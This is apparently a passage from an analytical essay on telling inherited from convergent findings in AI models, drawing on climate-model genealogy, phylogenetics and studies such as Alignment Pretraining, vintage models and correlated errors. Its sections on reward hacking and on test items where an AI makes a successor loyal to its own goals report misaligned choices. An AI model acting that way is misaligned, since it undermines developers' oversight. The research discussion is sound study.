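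AI lineages also fork, as when developers train one copy of a pretrained language model on human preferences and another on checkable tasks. If only one copy then shows some behaviour, pretraining alone can't explain the difference, because both copies had the same pretraining. If both show it, pretraining could still be the cause. But the history of AI isn't a tree, a complication Galton would have recognized. AlphaGo Zero, for example, has more than one parent, because it took its network design from image classifiers and its self-play from earlier game programs.

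Climate science is probably the closest precedent, because climate models, like AI models, are software that people build by modifying earlier software. Scientists often average the predictions of many climate models and treat agreement among them as a reason for confidence. But Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019) that research groups share literature, ideas, evaluation data and sections of code. RealClimate (2018), a site written by climate scientists, distinguishes two ways agreement can mislead. The models may be near-copies, or they may have been built separately but rely on the same false assumption about the world.

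Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 amounted to. They compared the models with observations of the late twentieth century on 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover. They removed the part of each model's error that matched the average error of all the models, then measured how similar the remaining errors were. The 24 models counted as about 7.5 independent models by one method and 9 by another. When they left the common error in, the first method gave only three or four.

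That method uses a different formula from the one above. It computes (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between all pairs of models and describe how the variation is spread across independent directions. The correlations need not be equal, but if they all equal ρ, the formula reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²). Five cases at ρ = 0.8 would then count as 1.4 rather than 1.2, so an effective number is hard to interpret without its formula.

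Pennell and Reichler estimated that one more model of the same type would add 1 to 1.5% to the information in the set, compared with about 4% if the models were independent. Nine pairs of models were significantly alike and, judging by the documentation, pairs this similar came from the same centre or shared code. These pairs accounted for only part of the reduction in information, and some similarities extended across the whole set.

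*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traces the descent of 167 climate models using published papers, records and modelling centres' websites. Modellers often start a new model by copying and renaming an old one, so outsiders may think the two are unrelated. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) reports that the analysis found 12 main families, whose members tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties. Counting by family instead of by model partly reconciled two successive generations of models, which had disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

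Kuma and colleagues had to use records because similar outputs can come from shared code or from two models both coming close to the truth. They cite an experiment in which researchers built a family of water-flow models with a known ancestry and could not fully recover it from the models' outputs. The same ambiguity makes it hard to decide how much weight a copied model deserves. Counting a component many times is a mistake if modellers copied it because it was easy to obtain, but giving every copy less weight discards some of their judgement if they copied it because it was the best available, and AI developers copy for both reasons.

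### Which similarities point to a common source

Even without a full genealogy, one can ask whether a similarity looks inherited. Darwin thought that useful traits were almost worthless as evidence of common ancestry, since natural selection could have produced them separately. A shared trait that is useless is stronger evidence. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, worked out when Darwin was right.

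Let p be the probability that a species has some trait. If two species have separate ancestry, the probability that both have it is p × p. If they split from a common ancestor very recently, they are almost certain to match, so that probability is close to p. When both have the trait, the likelihood ratio in favour of common ancestry is therefore about p/p², or 1/p. This ratio is about 1.1 for a trait that 90% of species would have, and about 100 for a trait that 1% would have.

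The signal fades with time. In one simple model of evolution, the ratio becomes

1 + ((1 − p)/p) e^(−2rt),

where t is the time since the common ancestor and r is the rate at which the trait changes. At t = 0 this equals 1/p, and it approaches 1 as t grows. Sober and Steel then added natural selection. When selection pushes species towards a trait, sharing the trait is weaker evidence of common ancestry than sharing a neutral one. Sharing a trait that selection works against is stronger evidence than either.

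The genetic code, which specifies how cells translate genes into proteins, is an important exception. It is essential to all living things and nearly the same in all of them, yet biologists take this similarity as strong evidence of common ancestry. Sober and Steel explain this by stabilizing selection, which keeps a trait as it is instead of pushing species towards it from elsewhere. Many other codes might have worked as well, but once an organism depends on one, almost any change is harmful, so selection preserves a code that was originally arbitrary. Sober's wider claims about selection and ancestry remain in dispute, and Lewens, in *Backwards in Retrospect*, describes circumstances in which one could infer common ancestry even if selection were the only important force.

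A trait is useful to a trained system if it improves the training score, so separate systems can develop the same useful trait independently. Two chess programs may both value a queen above a pawn only because they both play chess. When two language models give the same odd wrong answer, that is stronger evidence that they share something besides their task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree on wrong answers more often when they share a developer or an architecture.

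The same reasoning applies to broad findings. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the designers wanted. Because it raises the score by definition, finding it in two systems is poor evidence that one inherited it from the other. But if both used the same peculiar trick to exploit an unrelated test, a common source would be a reasonable guess. AI may also have equivalents of the genetic code, such as training settings that developers keep because their other tools depend on them.

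A useful trait shared by two systems is weak evidence that they have a common source, but it isn't evidence that they don't. Their builders may have copied the objective that made the trait useful. Sober and Steel's analysis helps establish whether systems have a common source, but in AI the shared ingredient is often already known, and finding out whether it matters requires comparing them with systems that lack it.

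### Does agreement need independence?

Philosophers of science have argued about a general version of this problem. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins noted that every model of a complex system contains false simplifications. He argued that if several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those simplifications, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that the models Levins had in mind are not independent, because they share a core assumption by design.

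Several defenders of Levins have tried to say what kind of independence would be enough. William Wimsatt proposed that the methods should fail independently. If each of n methods has probability p of misleading us, and their failures are unrelated, the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Elisabeth Lloyd proposed instead that each result should support the hypothesis to the same degree whether or not one already knows the others.

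Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that these accounts fail to fit some of the best examples in science. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants to see whether the motion was peculiar to that species. He also tried powdered minerals to see whether it came from some vital force in living matter, and the particles still moved. Later researchers changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin cited this whole series of experiments in support of Einstein's explanation that invisible movements within the liquid push the particles around.

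Brown's experiments were far from independent. They used much the same apparatus, so a flaw in one would probably have been a flaw in the next, and seeing one kind of pollen move made it more likely that another would. In Schupbach's view, each new experiment counted despite these similarities because it could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. If a vital force caused the motion, for example, powdered rock should have stayed still, but it moved too.

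Schupbach also mentions a finding that did not survive a change of method. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures that biologists named mesosomes. Biologists later found that whether the structures appeared depended on how they prepared the sample, and concluded that the preparation was creating them. Any number of images made with the original method would have seemed to confirm that mesosomes were real.

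Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but not for many cases where scientists compare models. If several models of an epidemic all predict that an intervention will work, its success in the real world would not by itself explain why they agree. The explanation also requires each model to be a reliable guide to the real epidemic, and Harris argues that they can't all be reliable if they make incompatible assumptions about it.

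A further objection, from McLoone, Orzack and Sober in 2025, is that a mathematical model's implications are a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know them and would learn nothing from seeing them derived. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real scientists are not perfect reasoners. When they derive a result without some assumption, they learn that the result doesn't need it, and they can reasonably put more weight on the assumptions that remain. He adds that experiments are different, because an experimental result is itself evidence about the world.

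Lehtinen also objects to Schupbach's formal conditions because they require the favoured hypothesis to make the new result almost certain. Lehtinen thinks this is realistic only when the new case is so like the old ones that nobody expected a different result. The worked example above avoids this problem because its odds of 0.9 to 0.1 are informative without being near certainty.

*Derivational Robustness and Independence* distinguishes a small gain in confidence, which does not require independence, from high confidence, which requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions. Participants in the dispute often conflate the two.

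Most of this carries over to AI. Training a system and observing what it does is an experiment, so the objections about mathematical models have less force. Schupbach's criterion also agrees with the likelihoods here. Ten recurrences with the suspected factor present don't rule it out as the explanation, but one recurrence without it can count for a lot, even if the new system resembles the old ones in every other way. Harris's objection still applies when researchers use a small network as a stand-in for a large one, because they have to argue that the small network is a reliable guide. One well-chosen case can rule out one rival explanation, but confidence in convergence requires ruling out every shared factor that could explain the finding, including any that nobody has thought of.

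### Crossing the factors

Replacing one factor at a time is the obvious way to rule out rival explanations, but it can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose researchers train systems on either old or new data, with either the old objective or a new one, and record how many show a certain weakness. The figures here are invented.

| | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 90% | 90% |
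| **New data** | 90% | 10% |

Either the old data or the old objective is enough to cause the weakness, which mostly disappears when both are replaced (bottom right cell). Researchers who start from the top left and change only the data, or only the objective, still see the weakness in 90% of systems. If they test only those two changes, they might wrongly conclude that neither factor matters and that the weakness is convergent.

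Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Changing the data makes no difference with the old objective (90 − 90 = 0) but lowers the rate by 80 points with the new one (10 − 90 = −80). The size of the interaction is the difference between these two effects, 80 points.

An interaction can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the weakness needs both the old data and the old objective, only the top left cell will show 90% and the other three will show 10%. If one team changed only the data and another changed only the objective, each could mistake the necessary condition it found for the whole cause.

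A crossed, or factorial, experiment tests every combination of the factors. With two versions each of the data, the optimizer and the objective, there are eight combinations. Researchers who can run only four can choose them so that each version of a factor appears once with each version of every other factor. But then the results cannot separate the effect of each factor from the interaction of the other two. Each combination also needs several training runs from different random starting points to show how much the result varies by chance. These repeated runs do not count as additional paradigms, and they cannot show the effect of the factors they share.

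The two versions of a factor should also differ enough to test the claim. To learn whether a finding depends on human text in general, researchers need something like self-play or simulated data, not a second collection of web text.

The history of AI is a poor substitute for such an experiment because developers usually changed several things at once, as they did in moving from image classifiers to language models. The historical record therefore tends to fill only the top left and bottom right cells of the table. If a finding disappears between those two cells, one can't tell which change removed it. If it survives, neither old ingredient was necessary, but the finding may still depend on anything that stayed the same.

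In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a partly crossed comparison of the internal representations of 44 image and language models. They rotated one model's coordinates to match another's, then tested whether the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", points in the same direction in both models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of image models, and 0.49 for pairs with one of each.

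All 44 models are transformers, so their shared architecture could explain the agreement. Shang and colleagues therefore also compared untrained networks with random parameters and found almost no agreement, which rules out the architecture acting alone. But transformers might still tend towards the same arrangement once trained, while a different architecture would not. Testing this would require trained models with another architecture. The lower score for mixed pairs is similarly hard to interpret, because image and language models differ in their data and, in most cases, their objectives too.

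Shang and colleagues describe their models as "independently trained", which means that the models came from separate training runs. Separate runs can still share ingredients. All of these used gradient descent, so comparing the models cannot show what gradient descent contributed.

Suppose that the rate of some finding is a + bD + cO + dDO + gG, where D, O and G are 1 if a system has the old data, the old objective and gradient descent, and 0 if it doesn't, and d is the interaction between data and objective. If every system uses gradient descent, G is always 1, so the experiment can only estimate the sum a + g, however many systems it includes. The finding might be just as common without gradient descent, or might never occur without it, and the results would look the same. The estimates of b, c and d would also absorb any interactions between gradient descent and the other two factors.

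## Shared human data

Researchers can change a model's training data without changing anything else much more easily than they can change gradient descent alone. In separate recent experiments on language models, researchers filtered out text about AI, scrambled the numbers in web pages, and replaced the web with books and newspapers from before 1931.

### How data carries a finding forward

The simplest confound is that two models learn from the same text and so pick up the habits and mistakes of the people who wrote it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that modern language models differ in ability and behaviour but are closely related, because all of them learned from the web, directly or indirectly.

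A finding can also carry over by a more unusual route, through text about AI. People write about AI systems in research papers, news stories and fiction, and developers later collect that writing with the rest of the web. A paper reporting that chatbots deceive their users then becomes part of the next model's training data about how chatbots behave. If that model also deceives its users, the finding may have survived partly because researchers published it. AlphaGo Zero could not have acquired a weakness this way because it learned from no text.

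The third route is through other models. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student comes to resemble the teacher, including its mistakes, even if the student's developers never collected any of the teacher's training text. Synthetic text is a looser version of this, in which developers have an existing model write documents, questions or ratings and use them to train a new one. Levine and colleagues name distillation and synthetic data as the indirect ways models learn from the web.

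This kind of inheritance is easy to miss because it may not show up in a list of the training documents. A developer could replace every web page in the corpus and still reintroduce some of the web's influence by using a web-trained model to grade the new model's answers.

### Number patterns in models and in raw counts

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores each one as a list of adjustable values called an embedding. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the embeddings of the whole numbers from 0 to 999. They wanted to know whether the embeddings contain patterns that repeat at regular intervals as one counts upwards. For this they used the Fourier transform

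F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ x(n) e^(−2πiνn),

where x(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is 1,000, and the sum runs over all the numbers. If the embeddings contain a strong pattern that repeats every T numbers, F has a spike at the frequency ν = 1/T.

Every pretrained model that Fu and colleagues examined had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods for learning word embeddings. Fu and colleagues then counted how often each number appears in a collection of web text, and the counts had the same spikes. This is probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 47 or 103.

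A spike does not mean that a model has organized its numbers in a usable way. To check this, Fu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the remainder of n after division by T from the embedding. For T = 10 the remainder is just the last digit. They scored the probe by

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. A score of 85.4% at T = 10 means that the probe gets the last digit right about 87% of the time.

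Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of readability. Their example places each number n on a line at the point A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋. The first term depends on the remainder and creates the spike. The second depends on how many whole Ts fit into n and does not change the spike, whatever the size of B. If B is small, numbers with the same remainder cluster together and a linear probe can separate the clusters. If B is large, the numbers lie in their usual order and the remainders cycle along the line, so a linear probe does little better than chance.

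Fu and colleagues trained transformers of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, disrupting one aspect of the text at a time to see what produces the readable structure.

| What the transformer could learn from | Probe score for the last digit (κ, %) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text in windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
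| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| No two numbers visible together | 45.0 |
| Text in windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The swapped version kept every word in place but replaced the numbers in each passage with numbers from other documents. These still followed one another in realistic sequences but were unrelated to the surrounding words. The fall from 85.4 to 28.8 shows that much of the readable structure comes from the association between numbers and their contexts. The spikes remained after every disruption, including the last, which preserved only how common each number was, so frequency alone is enough to produce them.

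Fu and colleagues next kept the text fixed and varied the architecture and the optimizer. AdamW and Muon are both forms of gradient descent. AdamW adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, while Muon reshapes the update to a whole matrix of parameters.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

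Muon did better with two of the architectures and AdamW with the third, so the optimizer and the architecture interact. The Muon runs still used AdamW to update the embeddings, so the comparison is narrower than the column headings indicate.

The LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, had larger spikes than the transformer but scored at chance. Using fewer layers made no difference. Adding residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past a layer, raised the score to 39 for the last digit and 85 for telling odd from even numbers.

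None of these networks shows whether the structure requires gradient descent. PPMI, a simpler method in the same study, builds embeddings from counts of which words occur near each other, normally without gradient descent. It scored 27.1 on the same text, so it seems that a weak version of the structure can be obtained from the text without gradient descent.

### Models that saw only arithmetic

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random initial weights on addition problems alone, with no human prose. Whether the structure appeared depended on how the numbers were split into tokens.

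With numbers of up to nine digits, each token held three digits. To add 456 and 700 within one token, the model has to write 156 and carry 1, so it must compute the remainder after division by 1,000. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 help because all three numbers divide 1,000. Models trained with either optimizer developed the spikes and had nearly perfect probe scores.

When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, nothing carried over and the task did not require remainders. In this setup, the results varied with the optimizer and the random starting values. Models trained with Muon had spikes at unrelated frequencies and scored near chance. With AdamW, one run suddenly learned to solve new problems late in training and the other never did. Two runs per optimizer are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

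When models learned to add in base 15 instead of base 10, probes could read remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain the difference by factorization. Ten is 2 × 5 and fifteen is 3 × 5, so addition in those bases splits into smaller independent problems, but sixteen is a power of a single prime, so addition in base 16 does not.

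### Does "convergent evolution" fit?

Fu and colleagues call their results convergent evolution, meaning that different systems develop the same representation because they share constraints from the training data and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They compare this to the separately evolved eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, but the spikes were already in the text before any model was trained on it.

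Lineage is therefore the better description of the spikes. A system that never learned from human writing would have no reason to represent 50 differently from 47 just because people mention 50 more often. Models trained on many different collections of text have the spikes, which is a good reason not to attribute them to one particular web corpus. They can still be attributed to text by people who count in tens, which the builders of all these models copied.

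The readable structure is closer to parallelism. Several architectures developed it separately while training to predict text, but they relied on the same associations between numbers and words. Damaging those associations removed most of the structure.

The models trained on arithmetic are the best evidence of convergence, because they developed the same structure without any text. But people chose base ten and the three-digit tokens, and changing either could change or remove the pattern. All these models were also transformers trained by gradient descent. The experiment therefore supports a claim such as "transformers that have to compute remainders tend to organize numbers by remainder", but not the broader claim that capable learners in general represent numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

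Fu and colleagues draw the more general lesson that when researchers find the same pattern inside two models, it may be a statistical feature of the training text, and they should check whether the pattern is present before any training.

### Removing text about AI

For safety, the more important question is whether models behave badly because they learned from descriptions of AI behaving badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

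For one model, Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to filter out documents that discussed AI and documents that portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in a negative light. The filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training phase, and they repeated some of the remaining ones to fill the gap. They trained two other models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice. The AI chose the misaligned action (contrary to what its developers or users want) in one set of synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other.

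The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, and held out the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
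|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, so text about AI probably contributes to these choices. But adding stories of misaligned AI did not raise the rate on the held-out questions, as it should have if more such text simply meant more misaligned choices. The web may already contain so many of these stories that more make little difference. Part of the filter's effect may also have come from other material in the documents it removed. Each condition had only one training run, so it is hard to tell how much the rates would vary by chance.

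The filtered model still chose the misaligned action 31% and 22% of the time. There are several reasons not to take these remaining choices as a sign that capable models become misaligned without reading about misalignment.

The first is the test's format, a choice between two options. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders. A rate of 31% could therefore come from a model that usually favours the aligned action but often fails to follow the question. Even the unfiltered model's 45% is close to the rate expected from guessing. These rates measure a preference between two written options, and nobody observed the models taking any of the actions.

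The filter also left in human writing about power, including descriptions of people lying to their employers, clinging to office and resisting their own replacement. A model could apply what it learned from these descriptions to an AI character. Since the filter worked from a list of terms, it must have missed some discussions of AI that used other words. The misaligned choices that remained after filtering show at most that explicit discussion of AI is not the only source of such choices.

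The stories about aligned AI had a large effect on the new model, which may have learned from their portrayal of AI, from the judgement of the models that wrote them, or from both. Six existing models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the synthetic documents, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions. Developers had already trained most of these models to behave as well-mannered assistants.

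Further training as an assistant did not erase the differences. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model given stories of aligned AI. But the model given extra stories of misaligned AI chose it less often than the unfiltered one. A behaviour can therefore be common in the data and still become less common in the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

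### Replacing the web with older text

Vintage models change much more of the data. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*, which proposes using such models to study people, still listed talkie among the largest vintage models.

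Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but trained on web text. Comparing the twins is a direct way to answer their question of how much of what researchers believe about language models is about human language and culture in general, and how much is about the web.

In the first comparisons, the twins performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from subject matter and partly from errors in converting printed pages to text. In their experiments, a model trained on old books converted by standard software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning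 of the converted text raised this to about 70%. The twins' training text therefore differs in quality as well as age, and either difference could explain a failure to find some behaviour in talkie.

A programming test is more relevant to findings that survive a change of paradigm. Levine and colleagues showed a series of vintage models a few short programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after their training texts end, and asked them to write new ones. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts, but improved slowly with size. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were this simple, but they suggest that learning from a few examples, one of the abilities Steinhardt discussed, does not depend entirely on web text or previous exposure to code.

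### What leaks into a vintage model

Old text is hard to separate from modern text. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Software based on modern models is better at reading scanned pages, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription.

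Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, for leaked knowledge by asking about historical events. Answers from the conversational version of talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff and 53.3% of those before it. When the correct year was also required, the figures were 0.0% and 34.5%. These results are reassuring about historical facts, but models that recall only about half of the events before their cutoff may also contain leaked facts that they cannot recall.

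Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to library records that gave the year a journal started instead of the year of the volume. As a result, a model with a 1913 cutoff had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They warn that later social values may also leak in, and are harder to detect than facts. Leaked values matter more than leaked facts for findings about behaviour. Any chance of contamination also makes a recurrence weaker evidence, and much weaker in the earlier worked example.

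An early cutoff also leaves some stories about artificial beings in the training data. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots destroying humanity, appeared in 1920. If talkie predicted that machines would rebel, it might have learned this from fiction.

### A modern teacher for an old model

The conversational version of talkie has a more direct link to the present. A model that has only learned to continue old text converses poorly, so Levine and colleagues trained talkie further. They began with questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had talkie respond to synthetic requests and trained it towards the responses that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated more highly. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out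 of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations it had with another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After the process, the smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists popular on websites. It had little chance to learn that habit from books of the 1920s. If it had learned a more serious habit the same way, such as telling users what they want to hear, a researcher might have mistaken this for evidence that the habit arises without the web.

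GPT-1900, another vintage model, learned to converse from answers that modern models wrote freely. Luo and colleagues allowed TypewriterLM to learn only from answers whose words came from a passage published before 1914 or a short list of common function words. In a head-to-head comparison of responses, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, so the restriction did not make its responses much worse. Even with this restriction, a modern model wrote some of the questions and helped select the answers. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges, which would remove more of this influence.

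*Chronologic* (2026) tested how well language models, including talkie, represent the past. It found that all of them showed at least some of a shared style that distinguishes their writing from people's, though a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training showed it least. A vintage model might get this style from its modern judge or from the way language models produce text. Comparing talkie with a version that had no modern teacher would help distinguish these explanations.

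### The safety tests that are missing

Published tests of vintage models mostly cover knowledge, abilities and style. Levine and colleagues report no tests for deception, power-seeking or reward hacking, and safety evaluations of other vintage models are hard to find. This is a serious gap, because comparing talkie with its modern twin on such tests would give direct evidence of whether these findings depend on web data.

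Researchers would do best to test the two models before any conversational training, because neither would have learned from Claude yet. The questions that Tice and colleagues used refer to an AI, so researchers would have to rewrite them for a model trained on text up to 1930, perhaps with a steward or a secretary in place of the AI.

Rewriting test questions can itself change scores. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, removed the questions that needed modern knowledge, and rewrote the rest in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A change of wording alone can therefore move scores by about as much as Tice and colleagues' filter did. A fair safety comparison would have to give both models a modern and a period version of each question.

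### Why models make the same mistakes

Another way to look for shared data is to check whether models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

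More accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

Shared training data could explain this, because stronger models tend to learn from more text. Their corpora probably overlap more, so they would learn the same popular misconceptions. Some pairs may also be more closely connected than their developers have disclosed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. This suggests copying or distillation but does not prove either.

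The other explanation is that the questions are difficult in the same way for every model. Suppose every question has one tempting wrong answer, which a mistaken model picks 75% of the time, and two others that it picks 12.5% of the time each. If two models both miss a question and make their mistakes independently, they will pick the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or about 0.59. That is almost exactly the observed rate, without any shared data. Better models might agree more because they no longer miss the easy questions, and the ones they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

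The two explanations can also overlap. An answer may tempt any good reasoner, or only one that has seen the same misconception repeated across the web. The study compared models by company, architecture, size and accuracy, but did not measure how much training text they shared.

Forecasting raises the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro suggests shared web text, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

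The figure is high partly because of how Spiro calculates errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. If two forecasters pick random numbers between 0 and 1 on questions where half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The comparison with people is informative only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way.

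Spiro also argues that the models inherited human biases, because their average errors by topic had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared. That correlation covers only five topics, and some topics may be harder for both humans and models.

The form of a test can also produce shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from preferences for particular answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the content of the question. The pattern depended heavily on one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time.

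When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every arrangement of the answer options, just a marginal pattern remained. It was linked mainly to two pairs of near-identical models, one of which was Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, and Ali did not test whether common training data caused it. The study had little power to detect small groups of related questions, so it does not rule out shared gaps in knowledge. But it is a reason to rearrange the options before attributing the errors models share to common training text.

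Vintage models could also help here. On questions that someone in 1930 could have answered, talkie and its modern twin should often choose different wrong answers if their mistakes come from misconceptions peculiar to the web. If they choose the same wrong answers, the cause is more likely to be the questions themselves or misconceptions old enough to appear in both training sets.

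## Shared optimizers

A large neural network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and parameter settings that fit equally well may behave differently on new inputs. The optimizer determines which of these settings training reaches. If gradient descent tends towards one kind of solution, the networks it trains could all show the same finding for that reason alone, even if they learned from different data.

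### A worked example

The simplest exact case is linear regression with more weights than equations. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

Let the error be L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its slope is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). The gap between the prediction, w₁ + 2w₂, and 5 halves with each step, and the weights approach (1, 2).

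This is the solution of smallest norm, the one closest to (0, 0). Every solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for some number t. Since (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, the squared distance from zero is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. The same argument works for any number of weights and equations, because gradient descent moves the weights only along linear combinations of the training inputs, and the difference between any two solutions is at right angles to all of those inputs.

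The choice affects the model's predictions on new inputs. For the input (1, 0), the prediction is w₁, and any value of w₁ can fit the training example.

| Training method | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (4, 0) | (4.2, 0.4) | 4.2 |
| Equal-sized steps in both weights, from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Steps only in the weight with the steeper slope, from (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

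A thousand models trained by the first method would all predict 1. Their agreement would show nothing about what other learners do with the same example.

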